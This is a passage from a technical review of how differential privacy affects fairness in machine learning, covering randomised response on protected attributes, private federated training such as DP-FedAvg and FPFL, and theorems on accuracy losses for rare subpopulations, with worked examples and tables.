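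Makhlouf and colleagues likewise found that noise left the accuracy gap unchanged on Adult but widened it on Compas and the artificial data. The noise often reduced accuracy for one group while barely affecting the other. Yao and Juarez's survey presents this study as confirming the findings of Carey and colleagues. But Carey and colleagues did not measure gaps in predictions, and the two studies reached opposite conclusions about accuracy losses.

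Which group loses more accuracy depends partly on how common the positive outcome is. Makhlouf and colleagues varied the income that counted as "high" in the Adult data. Women lost more accuracy when the threshold was $10,000 or about $26,000, but men lost more at the usual $50,000, as they did under DP-SGD in Xu and colleagues' experiments. In some cases, adding noise made a nearly fair model less fair.

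### Dividing the budget between attributes

When people randomise several attributes separately, the budgets for each attribute add up to the total ε. The usual choice is an equal split, but Arcolezi and colleagues gave each attribute a share proportional to its number of possible values, because attributes with many values need a larger budget to remain informative.

In the Adult data, sex has 2 values, race has 5, native country has 41 and age has 74. With a total ε of 1, an equal split gives sex a budget of 0.25, so 56% of reports of sex are true. The proportional split gives it 2/122, or 0.016, so the reports are almost random. Even at a total ε of 50, only 69% are true under the proportional split. The proportional split kept the gap between men and women smaller on Adult at every budget, probably because it nearly erases sex from the training data. The total ε is therefore a poor measure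 of how much noise is added to the protected attribute.

Another option is to treat every combination of attributes as one answer, which preserves the relationships between them when the reported answer is true. But the four Adult attributes have 30,340 possible combinations, so even at ε = 8 a person would report the true one only 9% of the time. Makhlouf and colleagues found that this method narrowed gaps slightly more on Adult, where the sensitive attributes are closely related. At ε = 8, the difference in true positive rates was 38 points with combined answers and 43 with separate ones. On Compas, where the attributes are less closely related, separate answers did better. Under strict privacy budgets, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

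The form of the report also matters. RAPPOR, a protocol that Google has used, gives each possible answer its own bit and flips the bits independently. With a privacy budget of 1 for sex, 47% of records would list a person as both a man and a woman or as neither. Arcolezi and colleagues compared seven protocols and found that ordinary randomised response and subset selection best balanced privacy, performance and fairness overall. Subset selection reports a small set of possible answers and is identical to randomised response when the set contains one value.

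### When a noisy attribute reduces discrimination

Makhlouf and Arcolezi worked out when randomising a binary protected attribute narrows gaps in a classifier's decisions. In their analysis, the classifier predicts the most common outcome among training records with the same protected attribute a and the same other attributes x. Let Δ_a be the share of all records that have these values and a positive outcome, minus the share that have them and a negative outcome. The classifier predicts a positive outcome if Δ_a is at least zero. If p is the probability of a true report, noise changes this quantity to

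Δ′_a = pΔ_a + (1 − p)Δ_b

where b is the other group. A group's prediction can change only if the other group has the opposite majority outcome and a difference large enough to outweigh its own.

From this they proved that, among people with the same x, noise can narrow the gap in positive predictions or leave it unchanged, but cannot widen or reverse it. The result extends to the whole population if the other attributes are independent of the protected one and the data do not favour one group at some values of x and the other group at others. Noise also cannot widen the gap in true positive rates if the true outcome does not depend on the protected attribute among people with the same x.

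Real data usually contain proxies, which are attributes correlated with the protected one. When they do, noise still shifts the gap in favour of the disadvantaged group, but it can shift it too far. The table illustrates this using one of the artificial datasets, presented as 1,000 loan applications, with the number of applicants who repaid in brackets.

| Credit history | Group A | Group B | Decision without noise | Decision with strong noise |
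|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 270 (30) | 30 (0) | Reject both groups | Reject both groups |
| Fair | 200 (170) | 440 (170) | Approve A, reject B | Approve both groups |
| Good | 30 (30) | 30 (30) | Approve both groups | Approve both groups |

Without noise, the model approves 46% of group A and 6% of group B, a 40-point gap in favour of A. When ε falls below about 0.34, the reported groups are so mixed that the model approves everyone with a fair credit history, because 340 of all 640 such applicants repaid. It still approves 46% of group A but now approves 94% of group B, a 48-point gap in favour of B. Makhlouf and Arcolezi measured gaps of 39 and 46 points in the experiment on this dataset.

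The accuracy losses are also very unequal. Group A's accuracy stays at 88%, while group B's falls from 66% to 46% because the model now approves 270 applicants who did not repay. Makhlouf and Arcolezi leave equal accuracy to future work, but their formula implies this kind of inequality. At any x, noise can change the prediction for only one group, the one whose Δ is closer to zero, so only that group can lose accuracy there. The total losses would be equal only if one group's losses at some values of x matched the other group's losses at other values.

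In another artificial dataset, a 26-point gap remained at every privacy budget. The model already made the same prediction for both groups at each value of x, so the gap came entirely from differences in x between the groups, and no noise was added to x.

Results on the real datasets mostly matched the theory. Noise reduced the gap in positive predictions from 21 to 15 points on Compas and from 13 to 9 on LSAC, with little effect on overall accuracy. Results on the German credit data were unstable. Those data favour women among applicants with past late payments or defaults and men among applicants who had repaid as agreed, which violates the assumption that any discrimination always favours the same group.

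### Noise chosen to improve fairness

Ordinary randomised response gives both groups the same chance of a true report. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh searched for the probabilities that make the groups' outcomes in the training data as similar as possible at a given ε. For a binary attribute, they proved that members of the larger group should report truthfully half the time, and members of the smaller group with probability

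1 − e^(−ε)/2

At ε = ln 3, this is 5/6, or 83%. In the bank example, the gap between the reported groups' repayment rates would shrink to 2.4 points, compared with 4.3 under ordinary randomised response.

The larger group's reports stay random however large ε becomes, so the new method's advantage over ordinary randomised response is greatest under weak privacy, when ordinary reports are nearly all true. On the LSAC data, the new method almost halved the gaps between men and women in positive predictions and true positive rates as ε grew, with accuracy close to that of the non-private model. On Compas at ε = 1, the new method and FairProjection, which adjusts a model's predictions to make them fairer, were both 68.1% accurate, but the gap in positive predictions was 24.3 points with the new method and 26.8 with FairProjection.

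Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also proved a link between fairer data and fairer decisions, but only under restrictive conditions. The classifiers must be equally accurate and have the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness, and each group must make up the same share of both datasets. The optimal noise violates the last condition when the noisy data are compared with the original data. In the bank example, it raises the minority's apparent share from 10% to 53%. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, but the reported results do not include how much accuracy each group lost.

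A noisy protected attribute can also interfere with other methods for making a model fair. Chen and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with one that used adversarial debiasing, in which a second network learns to predict the protected attribute and the main network learns to prevent this. On the Adult and Compas datasets, more noise narrowed the gaps between groups in the ordinary network but widened them in the debiased one. The debiased network needs accurate attributes to correct bias that enters through proxies. Chen and colleagues propose using a small set of true attributes to correct the noisy ones before debiasing.

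### Noise during data preparation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which records vary most and describes each record by its position along a few of them. DP-PCA adds noise to the calculation of these directions. Unlike randomised response, it requires a trusted party to hold the original records.

Yao and Juarez describe an experiment in which Noe and colleagues applied DP-PCA to CivilComments, a collection of online comments. DP-PCA had no significant effect on equalized odds or on the equality of average loss between groups. However, Noe and colleagues also successfully attacked models that used features from DP-PCA.

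A likely explanation is that the privacy guarantee covers only the directions. Training a classifier on each person's position along those directions uses the private records again, and immunity to post-processing does not cover this second use. If so, the groups may have fared equally well because the classifier was trained without privacy protection.

### What the same ε protects

The fairness results for randomised response raise a similar concern. Suppose Maria randomises her sex at ε = ln 3 but sends her income, occupation and repayment history unchanged. DP-SGD with the same ε would limit what the finished model reveals about her entire record, including whether it was in the training set. Randomising one column does not provide that protection, so an attacker could still use the other columns to work out that the bank had trained on her record. But it does hide Maria's true answer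 about her sex from the bank itself, which DP-SGD would not do.

Even that protection can be weak if the other columns contain proxies. At ε = ln 3, Maria's report can change the bank's estimate of the odds that she is a woman by at most a factor of 3. If her occupation and marital status already make it 95% likely that she is a woman, the bank's estimate will stay between 86% and 98% whatever she reports. Arcolezi and colleagues randomised several attributes partly for this reason.

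Randomising the whole record would make the guarantee more comparable with DP-SGD's, but it takes far more noise. If a record has 12 yes-or-no columns and the total ε is 1, each column gets a budget of 1/12 and only 52% of the answers are true. Keeping 75% of them true would require a total ε of about 13. Combining the 12 columns into a single answer is no better at ε = 1, because there are 4,096 possible combinations and only about 1 person in 1,500 would report the true one.

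Large datasets can compensate for some of this noise. According to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024), estimating a proportion to within α takes roughly 1/(ε²α²) people when ε is small. An error of one percentage point therefore requires about 10,000 people at ε = 1, but 1.44 million at ε = 1/12. That error is 2% of the size of a group that makes up half the population, but 100% of the size of a group that makes up 1%. Estimating the smaller group's size to within a tenth of its true value would take about 144 million people at ε = 1/12.

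Yao and Juarez expect randomised response to make a model useless in most practical settings unless very many people contribute data. The small accuracy losses in the studies above are consistent with this, because most columns had no noise. Noise in every column could make accuracy equal across groups only by reducing the model to guessing. Noisy labels alone did this in the ACSEmployment data at ε = 0.001, where accuracy was about 50% for both groups.

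## Federated training with clipped and noisy updates

Federated learning, like local differential privacy, leaves Maria's record where it is. Her phone or her bank uses the true records to compute a change to a shared model and sends only that change. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct records from this change, so private versions clip it and add noise. The effect of clipping and noise on the model's accuracy for a group depends partly on whether the group's members are spread across many clients or concentrated in a few.

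### Federated averaging and DP-FedAvg

Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced federated averaging in 2017 and a private version, DP-FedAvg, in 2018. One round of DP-FedAvg has five steps:

1. The server picks m clients at random and sends them the current model, G_t.
2. Each client trains the model on its own records for one or more passes, which gives a local model L_k.
3. The client computes its update, Δ_k = L_k − G_t.
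4. Clipping shortens long updates: Δ̄_k = Δ_k × min(1, C/‖Δ_k‖).
5. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise and applies the average: G_{t+1} = G_t + (1/m) × (Σ Δ̄_k + N(0, z²C²I)).

Ordinary federated averaging doesn't clip updates or add noise. It also gives more weight to clients with more records, so the model fits those clients best (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*). The version above gives every client the same weight.

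DP-FedAvg treats a client much as DP-SGD treats a record, but a client takes many training steps before its update is clipped. The update can be large because the client has unusual data, or because it has more records and so takes more steps.

### What the privacy guarantee covers

Papers on private federated learning use the same symbol, ε, for guarantees that protect different things.

| Guarantee | What it hides | Who adds the noise |
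|---|---|---|
| Whole client | Everything one client holds, from anyone who sees the model | The server, or a secure computation that reveals only the noisy sum |
| One record | A single record held by a client | Usually each client, while it trains |
| Local DP for updates | Everything one client holds, even from the server | Each client, before it sends its update |

If the client is Maria's phone, a whole-client guarantee protects all her messages together, while a record-level guarantee protects each message individually. If the client is her bank, a record-level guarantee protects her loan record, while a whole-client guarantee protects the bank's entire contribution.

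Adding noise on the client does not by itself give local DP for the whole update. A bank that runs DP-SGD on its own records sends only noisy updates, but its ε may cover just one record. Local DP for the whole update must hide everything the client holds, which takes far more noise. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning*, rejected local DP because it often makes models much less useful. They relied instead on secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

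### Groups spread across clients and groups concentrated in a few

Suppose 100 banks, each with 100 customers, train a model together, and 10% of all customers belong to a minority. Each majority record moves its bank's update by 0.01 in one direction. Each minority record moves it by 0.05 in another direction, because the model does not yet fit the minority. The table shows the sum of the updates under a clipping bound of 1, with the majority's direction listed first.

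| Where the minority's records are | Sum without clipping | Sum with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in every bank | (90, 50) | (87, 49) |
| All in 10 banks | (90, 50) | (90, 10) |

When every bank has some minority customers, clipping shortens each update slightly but keeps the balance between the two directions. When ten banks hold all the minority's records, those banks send updates of length 5, and clipping removes 80% of each. The noise is the same in both cases, so in the second case it is about five times as large relative to the minority's contribution.

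DP-SGD would clip every record to a length of 0.01, which also gives a sum of (90, 10). Clipping whole updates could therefore harm a minority less than DP-SGD does if the minority is spread evenly across clients, but not if it is concentrated in a few. The example is simplified, because in real training each local step depends on the one before.

Concentration also determines what a fairness measure can detect. Some federated algorithms aim for similar performance on every client, and others for similar performance across demographic groups. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that a model that works for most users can score well on client-level fairness even if all the users it fails belong to the same group.

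### A language model trained on Reddit posts

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used DP-FedAvg to train a model that predicts the next word in a Reddit post. They used posts from 80,000 users, who averaged 247 posts each, and sampled 100 of them in each round. The model had 10 million parameters and a vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words, with a single placeholder for all other words.

Overall accuracy barely changed. The non-private model reached 18.3% after 1,000 rounds, and two private models exceeded 18% after 2,000 and 3,000 rounds. The private models used a smaller range of words, however, and their accuracy changed differently for different users:

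- Users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words lost accuracy.
- Users with large vocabularies had about the same accuracy as without privacy.
- Users with extremely small vocabularies gained a lot.

The gain came partly from how the researchers prepared the data. Users with tiny vocabularies mostly posted emojis and special symbols, and the researchers replaced all of these with the same placeholder. A model that favours very common words predicts this placeholder easily.

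Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the losses to clipping. Early in training, the model predicts only the most common words. Users who write simple text send small, similar updates that are not clipped, while those who write more complex text send larger updates, which lose more to clipping and noise. This explanation fits the results for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, but it would also predict a loss for those with the largest vocabularies. The paper's introduction reports that users with bigger vocabularies lost the most, which contradicts its results section.

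The paper reports only that ε was larger in this experiment than in the others, where the target was below 10. The stated settings imply an ε above 5,000 for a single round. One user could change the averaged update by up to 0.1, while the noise in each parameter had a standard deviation of 0.001, so the noise multiplier was 0.01, compared with 0.8 in the digit experiment.

The McMahan study that the experiment followed used 5,000 users per round, and at that scale the same noise would correspond to a multiplier of 0.5. The results are therefore more useful as a simulation of training at that scale than as a test of a model that protected these 80,000 people. The groups are defined by vocabulary, so the experiment does not show how the training would affect any demographic group.

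### A fairness constraint during federated training

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues tested demographic groups directly, with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2 covering all of a user's data. They designed an algorithm, FPFL, to narrow the gaps between groups. In each round, a user sends the gradient of the loss and three quantities for each group: the number of the user's records in it, the model's total error or accuracy on those records, and the gradient of that total. The algorithm clips this whole list, and the server receives only the noisy sum of the users' lists.

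The server then compares each group's result with the overall result. If the difference exceeds a tolerance α, a penalty weight for that group grows:

λ_a ← λ_a + γ × max(0, |overall − group a| − α)

γ sets how fast the weight grows. The next update lowers the loss and the weighted differences together, so a persistent gap has a growing influence on the updates.

With two groups, each user sends about three times as many numbers as in ordinary training, and noise must be added to all of them. Users also cannot apply the penalty over several local steps, as federated averaging would require. If a user's records all belong to one group, the gap on that user's device is always zero and the penalty has no effect.

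The first test used the Adult dataset, divided among about 16,280 simulated users with an average of two records each. The gap is the largest difference between a group's false negative rate and the overall rate. A false negative is a high-income person whom the model classifies as low-income. Each cell gives overall accuracy, then the gap in percentage points, for a network with one hidden layer and a network with three.

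| Training | Users per round | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no privacy | None | 85.7% / 7.1 | 85.8% / 7.0 |
| Federated, no privacy | 200 | 85.1% / 12.1 | 85.3% / 7.8 |
| Federated, clipping only | 200 | 84.4% / 16.9 | 84.8% / 16.0 |
| Federated, clipping and noise | 200 | 82.8% / 17.1 | 80.4% / 17.4 |
| Federated, clipping and noise | 1,000 | 84.7% / 14.8 | 84.7% / 16.7 |
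| FPFL, clipping and noise | 200 | 79.3% / 6.0 | 28.1% / 3.6 |
| FPFL, clipping and noise | 1,000 | 85.1% / 0.1 | 84.8% / 2.7 |

Clipping caused most of the increase in the gap. With 200 users per round, it added 4.8 points in the smaller network and 8.2 in the larger one, and noise added another 0.2 and 1.4.

FPFL closed most of the gap without reducing accuracy, but only with 1,000 users per round. With 200, noise sometimes reversed the sign of the correction, and the larger network ended with 28.1% accuracy. The gap of 0.1 points is also imprecise, because the test data include only about 550 women with high incomes, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points.

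FPFL does not satisfy equal utility loss here and is not designed to. Its gap between groups was far smaller than the non-private federated model's, so the groups' error rates must have changed by different amounts.

The second test used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, taken from FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters. The researchers left the digits of 45% of the writers black, turned those of another 45% blue, and made those of the last 10% look like blurred, rotated chalk on a blackboard. All of a writer's digits had the same style, so clients with chalk digits had no other kind. The paper reports overall accuracy and the largest difference between any group's accuracy and the overall figure. In the runs below, only the chalk group can account for that difference, so we can calculate separate accuracies for chalk and for pen (black and blue together).

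| Training | Overall | Chalk | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 96.0% | 82.6% | 97.6% |
| Clipping only | 94.6% | 78.0% | 96.6% |
| Clipping and noise | 80.7% | 39.8% | 85.6% |
| Clipping and noise, set as if there were 338,300 users | 95.1% | 79.4% | 97.0% |

With full privacy, accuracy fell by about 43 points on chalk digits and 12 on pen digits. This time, noise caused most of the loss, because only 100 of the 3,383 writers took part in each round. FPFL's accuracy gap was just 1.5 points, but its overall accuracy was 9.3%, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits.

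For the last row, the researchers set the noise as if the population were 100 times larger and used 2,000 users per round. Accuracy then fell by about 3 points for chalk and less than 1 for pen. In the same setting, FPFL reduced the gap from 15.7 to 7.4 points but lowered overall accuracy to 90.3%. A large population therefore makes the losses small, though still unequal, and leaves enough signal for a fairness constraint to reduce the gap.

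### Equal performance across clients

*FedFDP* (Ling, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm of the same name that aims for fairness between clients and does not consider demographic groups. Each client runs a modified form of DP-SGD on its own records, and the privacy guarantee, measured by ε, applies to individual records. Before clipping, the client multiplies each record's gradient by 1 + λΔ, where Δ is the loss on that record minus the average loss across clients. Records with higher loss therefore get more weight.

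As with other loss weights, clipping cancels much of this effect for gradients already longer than the bound, so the weighting works mainly by shrinking the gradients of records with below-average loss.

Ling and colleagues tested ten clients with very different mixes of image classes, at ε = 3.52. They measured unfairness as the variance of the loss across clients.

| Dataset | Accuracy: averaging without privacy / with privacy / FedFDP | Variance of loss: averaging without privacy / with privacy / FedFDP |
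|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% / 93.4% / 95.1% | 0.007 / 110 billion / 23 billion |
| FashionMNIST | 87.1% / 84.2% / 86.0% | 0.36 / 0.30 billion / 0.28 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.0% / 52.6% / 54.2% | 1.1 / 6.1 billion / 2.6 billion |

FedFDP had higher accuracy than private averaging on all three datasets, and its losses varied less between clients. But a variance of 23 billion means that clients' losses typically differed from the average by about 150,000, whereas guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Losses this large come from wrong predictions made with extreme confidence. A few such predictions can dominate the variance, so it is a poor measure of how much accuracy differed between clients, which the paper does not report.

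The measure also gave better scores to less accurate models. On FashionMNIST, FedFDP's variance was 1 million at ε = 1, where accuracy was 63%, and 380 million at ε = 4, where accuracy was 87%. FedFDP also did not always have the lowest variance. With 50 clients on CIFAR-10, the older algorithm q-FFL had a variance about 48 times lower, although it was less accurate.

A different approach is to stop forcing every client to share one model. Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi (2024), in *Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning*, group clients with similar data and train one model for each cluster. The method again protects single records, and each client adds its own noise because it does not trust the server. It has three stages:

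1. In the first round, each client computes its gradients on all its records at once, and the server sorts the clients into likely clusters by their noisy updates.
2. For some rounds, the server assigns each client to a cluster at random, using the probabilities from the first round.
3. Later, each client privately chooses the cluster model that is most accurate on its own records.

The large first batch reduces the noise that can hide differences between clusters. For a given noise multiplier, the variance of the noise in a client's update is roughly proportional to 1/b³, where b is the batch size, so doubling the batch size reduces the variance to about an eighth.

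The experiments used 21 clients in clusters of 3, 6, 6 and 6, with images rotated or labelled differently in each cluster. For values of ε from 3 to 15, the three clients in the smallest cluster had better accuracy overall under the proposed algorithm than under rival private algorithms, which more often failed to identify their cluster. The main comparison does not include a non-private model, so it does not show whether privacy reduced accuracy equally across clusters.

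Fairness here means fairness between clusters of clients. It would extend to a demographic group only if the group's records were concentrated in particular clients, as in the example with ten banks. If every bank has the same share of minority customers, the banks' updates look alike and clustering cannot produce a separate model for the minority.

### Noise in the protected attribute only

In *FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, October 2025), each client applies randomised response to the protected attribute, then trains with a penalty for differences between demographic groups. The server adjusts the penalty, much as in FPFL. The privacy guarantee covers only the protected attribute, so the updates can still reveal the rest of a person's record.

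The paper's headline figure, a reduction in discrimination of up to 42.9%, comes from a test on bank data with the fairness penalty but no privacy. The corresponding reductions were 38.9% on Adult and 29.4% on Compas.

The next table shows the results on Adult with both the penalty and privacy, using six clients and age as the protected attribute. Discrimination is the largest difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions, given in percentage points with the standard deviation over three runs. The chance of a true report assumes two age groups.

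| ε | Chance of a true report | Discrimination with FedPF | Lowest among four other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50% | 71.1 ± 19.1 | 65.6 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 71.5 ± 2.9 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 69.0 ± 22.9 | 74.5 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 39.6 ± 22.7 | 78.3 |
| 100 | 100% | 36.8 ± 25.9 | 82.7 |

In Sun and colleagues' results, FedPF had the second-least discrimination at the two strictest privacy budgets, although they write that it had the least even under strict privacy. It was clearly better than the other methods only at ε = 10 and above, where the reported ages are almost never false. Accuracy stayed near 84% at every budget, which is unsurprising because the other columns and the labels had no noise.

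Randomised response also makes gaps look smaller, which can prevent the penalty from applying. At ε = 0.69, a true gap of 30 points between two groups of equal size appears as 10, so a server that tolerates gaps of up to 10 points would not correct it.

### Measuring gaps when group membership is private

A server that wants to check a finished model faces a similar problem. It does not know which clients belong to which group, and performance itself can reveal membership if the model works worse for one group. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, let clients randomise both facts before reporting them. Let v be the model's performance on a client's data, on a scale from −1 to 1, and let a = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For two groups, one version works as follows:

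1. The client reports its true group with probability a and the other group otherwise.
2. If the reported group is false, the client replaces v with 0.
3. It rounds v to +1 with probability (1 + v)/2 and to −1 otherwise.
4. It reverses the sign with probability 1 − a and sends the result.

To estimate the average performance of a group with n members, the server adds up all the values reported for that group and divides by a(2a − 1)n. Clients who wrongly reported that group send +1 and −1 equally often, so their values cancel out on average. Their values still add random error, and for a small group these clients greatly outnumber the true members.

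The next table shows the results of these steps for one million clients at ε = 1. The error is the approximate standard error of a group's average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Group's share of clients | True members | Clients who report the group | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 315,000 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 274,000 | 15.5 |

An error of 15.5 points would hide most of the accuracy gaps that researchers have measured in working private models. Juarez and Korolova also found that error rises quickly for groups that make up less than 1% of clients.

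For two groups of equal size, keeping the error in the measured gap below 10 points with 99% probability requires a privacy budget of ε = 1.86 with 100,000 clients or ε = 0.63 with one million. Keeping the error below 1 point with the same budgets requires 10 million and 100 million clients, respectively. These calculated bounds are conservative, and services such as phone keyboards have enough users to meet them, but a network of 20 hospitals does not.

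The guarantee is also somewhat weaker than the paper's theorem states. At ε = 1, a member of group A with v = 1 reports "A, +1" with probability 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53. A member of group B does so with probability 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.13. The ratio is about 4.0, which corresponds to ε = 1.38. Each new measurement at this ε uses more of the privacy budget, so a server cannot check the gap after every round.

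This method measures only the accuracy gap between groups within one model. To measure how much accuracy each group lost because of private training, the server would also have to send the clients a non-private model, which would expose the records used to train it.

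## When the data allow equal loss

Some limits on equal loss come from the data and apply to every private algorithm. A model learns about one kind of person mainly from the records of similar people, and differential privacy restricts how much any algorithm can learn from a few records. Even a large group can therefore lose a lot of accuracy if few of its members resemble one another.

### Data with many rare subpopulations

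Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, analysed a population with a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones. In face photographs, a subpopulation could be one combination of hair colour, eyeglasses, facial hair and other attributes. The analysis uses four quantities:

- m, the number of training records.
- N, the number of rare subpopulations.
- p, the share of people who belong to any rare subpopulation, so that each one has a share of p/N.
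- c, the ratio N/m, which stays constant as the dataset grows.

Everyone in a subpopulation has the same correct label, which can't be predicted from the labels of other subpopulations. A rare subpopulation has p/c records on average, and the theorems on unfairness, in their general form, require this average to be at most 1. Collecting more data does not raise the average, because the number of rare subpopulations grows in proportion to the number of records.

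Suppose the bank has two records from one rare subpopulation, and both people repaid. If both had defaulted instead, a good model would change its prediction. But replacing two records can change the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most e^(2ε), ignoring δ. At ε = 0.3, that factor is about 1.8. A model that predicts repayment 90% of the time when both people repaid must still predict it at least 49% of the time when both defaulted.

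Sanyal and colleagues generalised this argument. If δ is small, any private algorithm misclassifies a subpopulation with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε records with a probability above (1 − f)/3, where f is the probability of the most likely label. At ε = 0.1, this applies to subpopulations with five records or fewer. They measured unfairness as the error rate for people in rare subpopulations minus the error rate for everyone, and proved that it is at least

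(1 − f)(1 − p)γ/3

Here γ approaches 1 as ε shrinks and c grows. With two equally likely labels and p = 0.2, the guaranteed difference is at most 13 percentage points. Overall error can stay low because the rare subpopulations make up a small share of the population.

Under another theorem in the paper, when ε is below 1.11 and δ is below 0.01, there are populations where overall error is at most 2.5% but the error rate for rare subpopulations is at least 50 percentage points higher. This theorem assumes that the algorithm never misclassifies a subpopulation with two or more records. If the labels are independent, no algorithm with ε and δ this small can meet that assumption. Changing two labels would have to raise the probability of some prediction from 0 to 1, but the privacy guarantee allows a rise to only about 0.04. The general bound is therefore better evidence, although it guarantees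 a much smaller difference.

### How much of this gap comes from privacy

These theorems are about the accuracy gap between groups within the private model. A non-private model would also do badly on subpopulations it has never seen, so the gap alone doesn't show that privacy causes unequal loss. Yao and Juarez nevertheless cite the theorems as proof that no private and reasonably accurate algorithm can cause equal utility loss on such data.

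A simple algorithm from the same paper lets us separate the two effects. It applies randomised response to the training labels, then predicts the majority label in each subpopulation and guesses where it has no records. Suppose the bank has 100,000 records and ε = 1, so randomised response flips 27% of the labels. The bank's 20,000 rare subpopulations together make up 20% of its customers, so each has one record on average.

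Without flipped labels, the algorithm is right for 82% of people in rare subpopulations, because it has to guess for the 37% of those subpopulations that have no records. With flipped labels, it is right for only 65%. The common subpopulations have thousands of records each and lose almost nothing. About half of the private model's 35-point accuracy gap between rare and common subpopulations therefore existed without privacy, but the losses from adding privacy are still very unequal.

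The result depends on whether the number of rare subpopulations grows with the data. With two million records and the same 20,000 rare subpopulations, each subpopulation would have 20 records on average, and private accuracy for their members would rise to about 98%. If the number of rare subpopulations also grew twentyfold, it would stay at 65%.

Real models can do better than this algorithm because they use similarities between subpopulations. If customers in similar occupations tend to repay for the same reasons, records from one occupation help the model predict repayment in another. The theorem assumes independent labels, which excludes this kind of learning.

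### Experiments on rare combinations

Sanyal and colleagues tested the prediction on CelebA by training a network to classify gender. They used 11 other attributes to divide the photographs into up to 2,048 subpopulations, and treated those with fewer than 40 test images as the minority. Stricter privacy budgets widened the accuracy gap while overall accuracy stayed high. On CIFAR-10, which has no such attributes, the minority consisted of images unlike most others in the dataset. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) lists the resulting accuracy gaps as about 7 points on CelebA and 10 on CIFAR-10.

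On CIFAR-10 and on law school data, the gap first widened as the privacy budget became stricter, then narrowed as the model stopped working. The law school test used private random forests, so the pattern is not specific to DP-SGD. A third theorem covers the strictest budgets, but with p = 0.2 and common subpopulations of 10% each, it requires ε to be below 0.0001 for 100,000 records. Even then, its upper bound on the difference in error rates is at least 66 percentage points with two equally likely labels. The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem that a failing model can have a small gap.

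When Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA by a different set of 11 attributes, the subpopulations were similar in size to those from the first set, but private training did not widen the accuracy gap for the rare ones in the same way. This may be because the second set of attributes had less effect on how a face looks, so the network could learn about rare combinations from common ones.

### Exact and approximate fairness

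Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even if the algorithm has complete knowledge of the population. But they also concluded that a private algorithm can learn a classifier that is approximately fair with high probability.

The original proof of the first conclusion contains an error, according to Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*. It gives two groups different true positive rates when both rates are 100%. Agarwal proved a stronger version, which applies to approximate fairness as well. The argument has four steps:

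1. Suppose δ = 0 and training on one dataset can produce a certain classifier. Training on a neighbouring dataset must then be able to produce it too, because multiplying a probability of zero by e^ε still gives zero. Repeating this step reaches every possible dataset.
2. If the algorithm always produces a fair classifier, everything it can produce must therefore be fair for every possible population.
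3. Any classifier that treats people differently is unfair for some population. If the bank's model approves Maria and rejects David, who belongs to another group, imagine a population where most people like David would repay and most people like Maria would default. Among those who would repay, the model approves everyone like Maria and nobody like David.
4. The only classifiers left give everyone the same answer.

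This proof requires that the algorithm always produce a fair classifier. An algorithm that produces an unfair classifier once in a million runs fails the condition in step 2, though few banks would object to using it. Cummings and colleagues' second result allows such rare failures. Yao and Juarez describe it as guaranteeing (ε, δ)-DP and approximately equal true positive rates once the dataset reaches a minimum size.

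A non-zero δ also invalidates step 1, because a classifier can then have a small probability of being output on one dataset and zero probability on its neighbour. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms that combine DP with equalized odds. *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) explains that these algorithms do not contradict the impossibility result because they use a non-zero δ.

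*On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, no classifier with exactly equal true positive rates can have non-trivial accuracy, even without a privacy requirement.

The positive result is also consistent with the theorem on rare subpopulations. Cummings and colleagues considered groups that stay the same as the dataset grows, so each group eventually has plenty of records. In Sanyal and colleagues' setting, the number of rare subpopulations grows as fast as the number of records. A bank could therefore have enough data for a private model to be almost equally accurate for men and women, but too little for the model to learn about each rare combination of sex, occupation and birthplace.

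Neither result directly concerns equal utility loss. However, Mangold and colleagues proved that under output perturbation, a private model's accuracy approaches the non-private model's for every group. When this happens, every group's loss approaches zero, so the differences between the groups' losses do too.

### Losses in large medical datasets

In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (2024), Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues tested DP-SGD on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital. They first trained a network without privacy on 210,652 public chest X-rays, then trained it privately on 153,502 of the hospital's images. The task was to detect eight conditions. The table gives the average AUC-ROC, multiplied by 100, and how many points each group lost under private training.

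| Patients | Training images | AUC-ROC without privacy | Loss at ε = 7.89 | Loss at ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100,659 | 89.5 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| Women | 52,843 | 90.1 | 2.4 | 6.2 |
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 91.6 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 91.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 89.7 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
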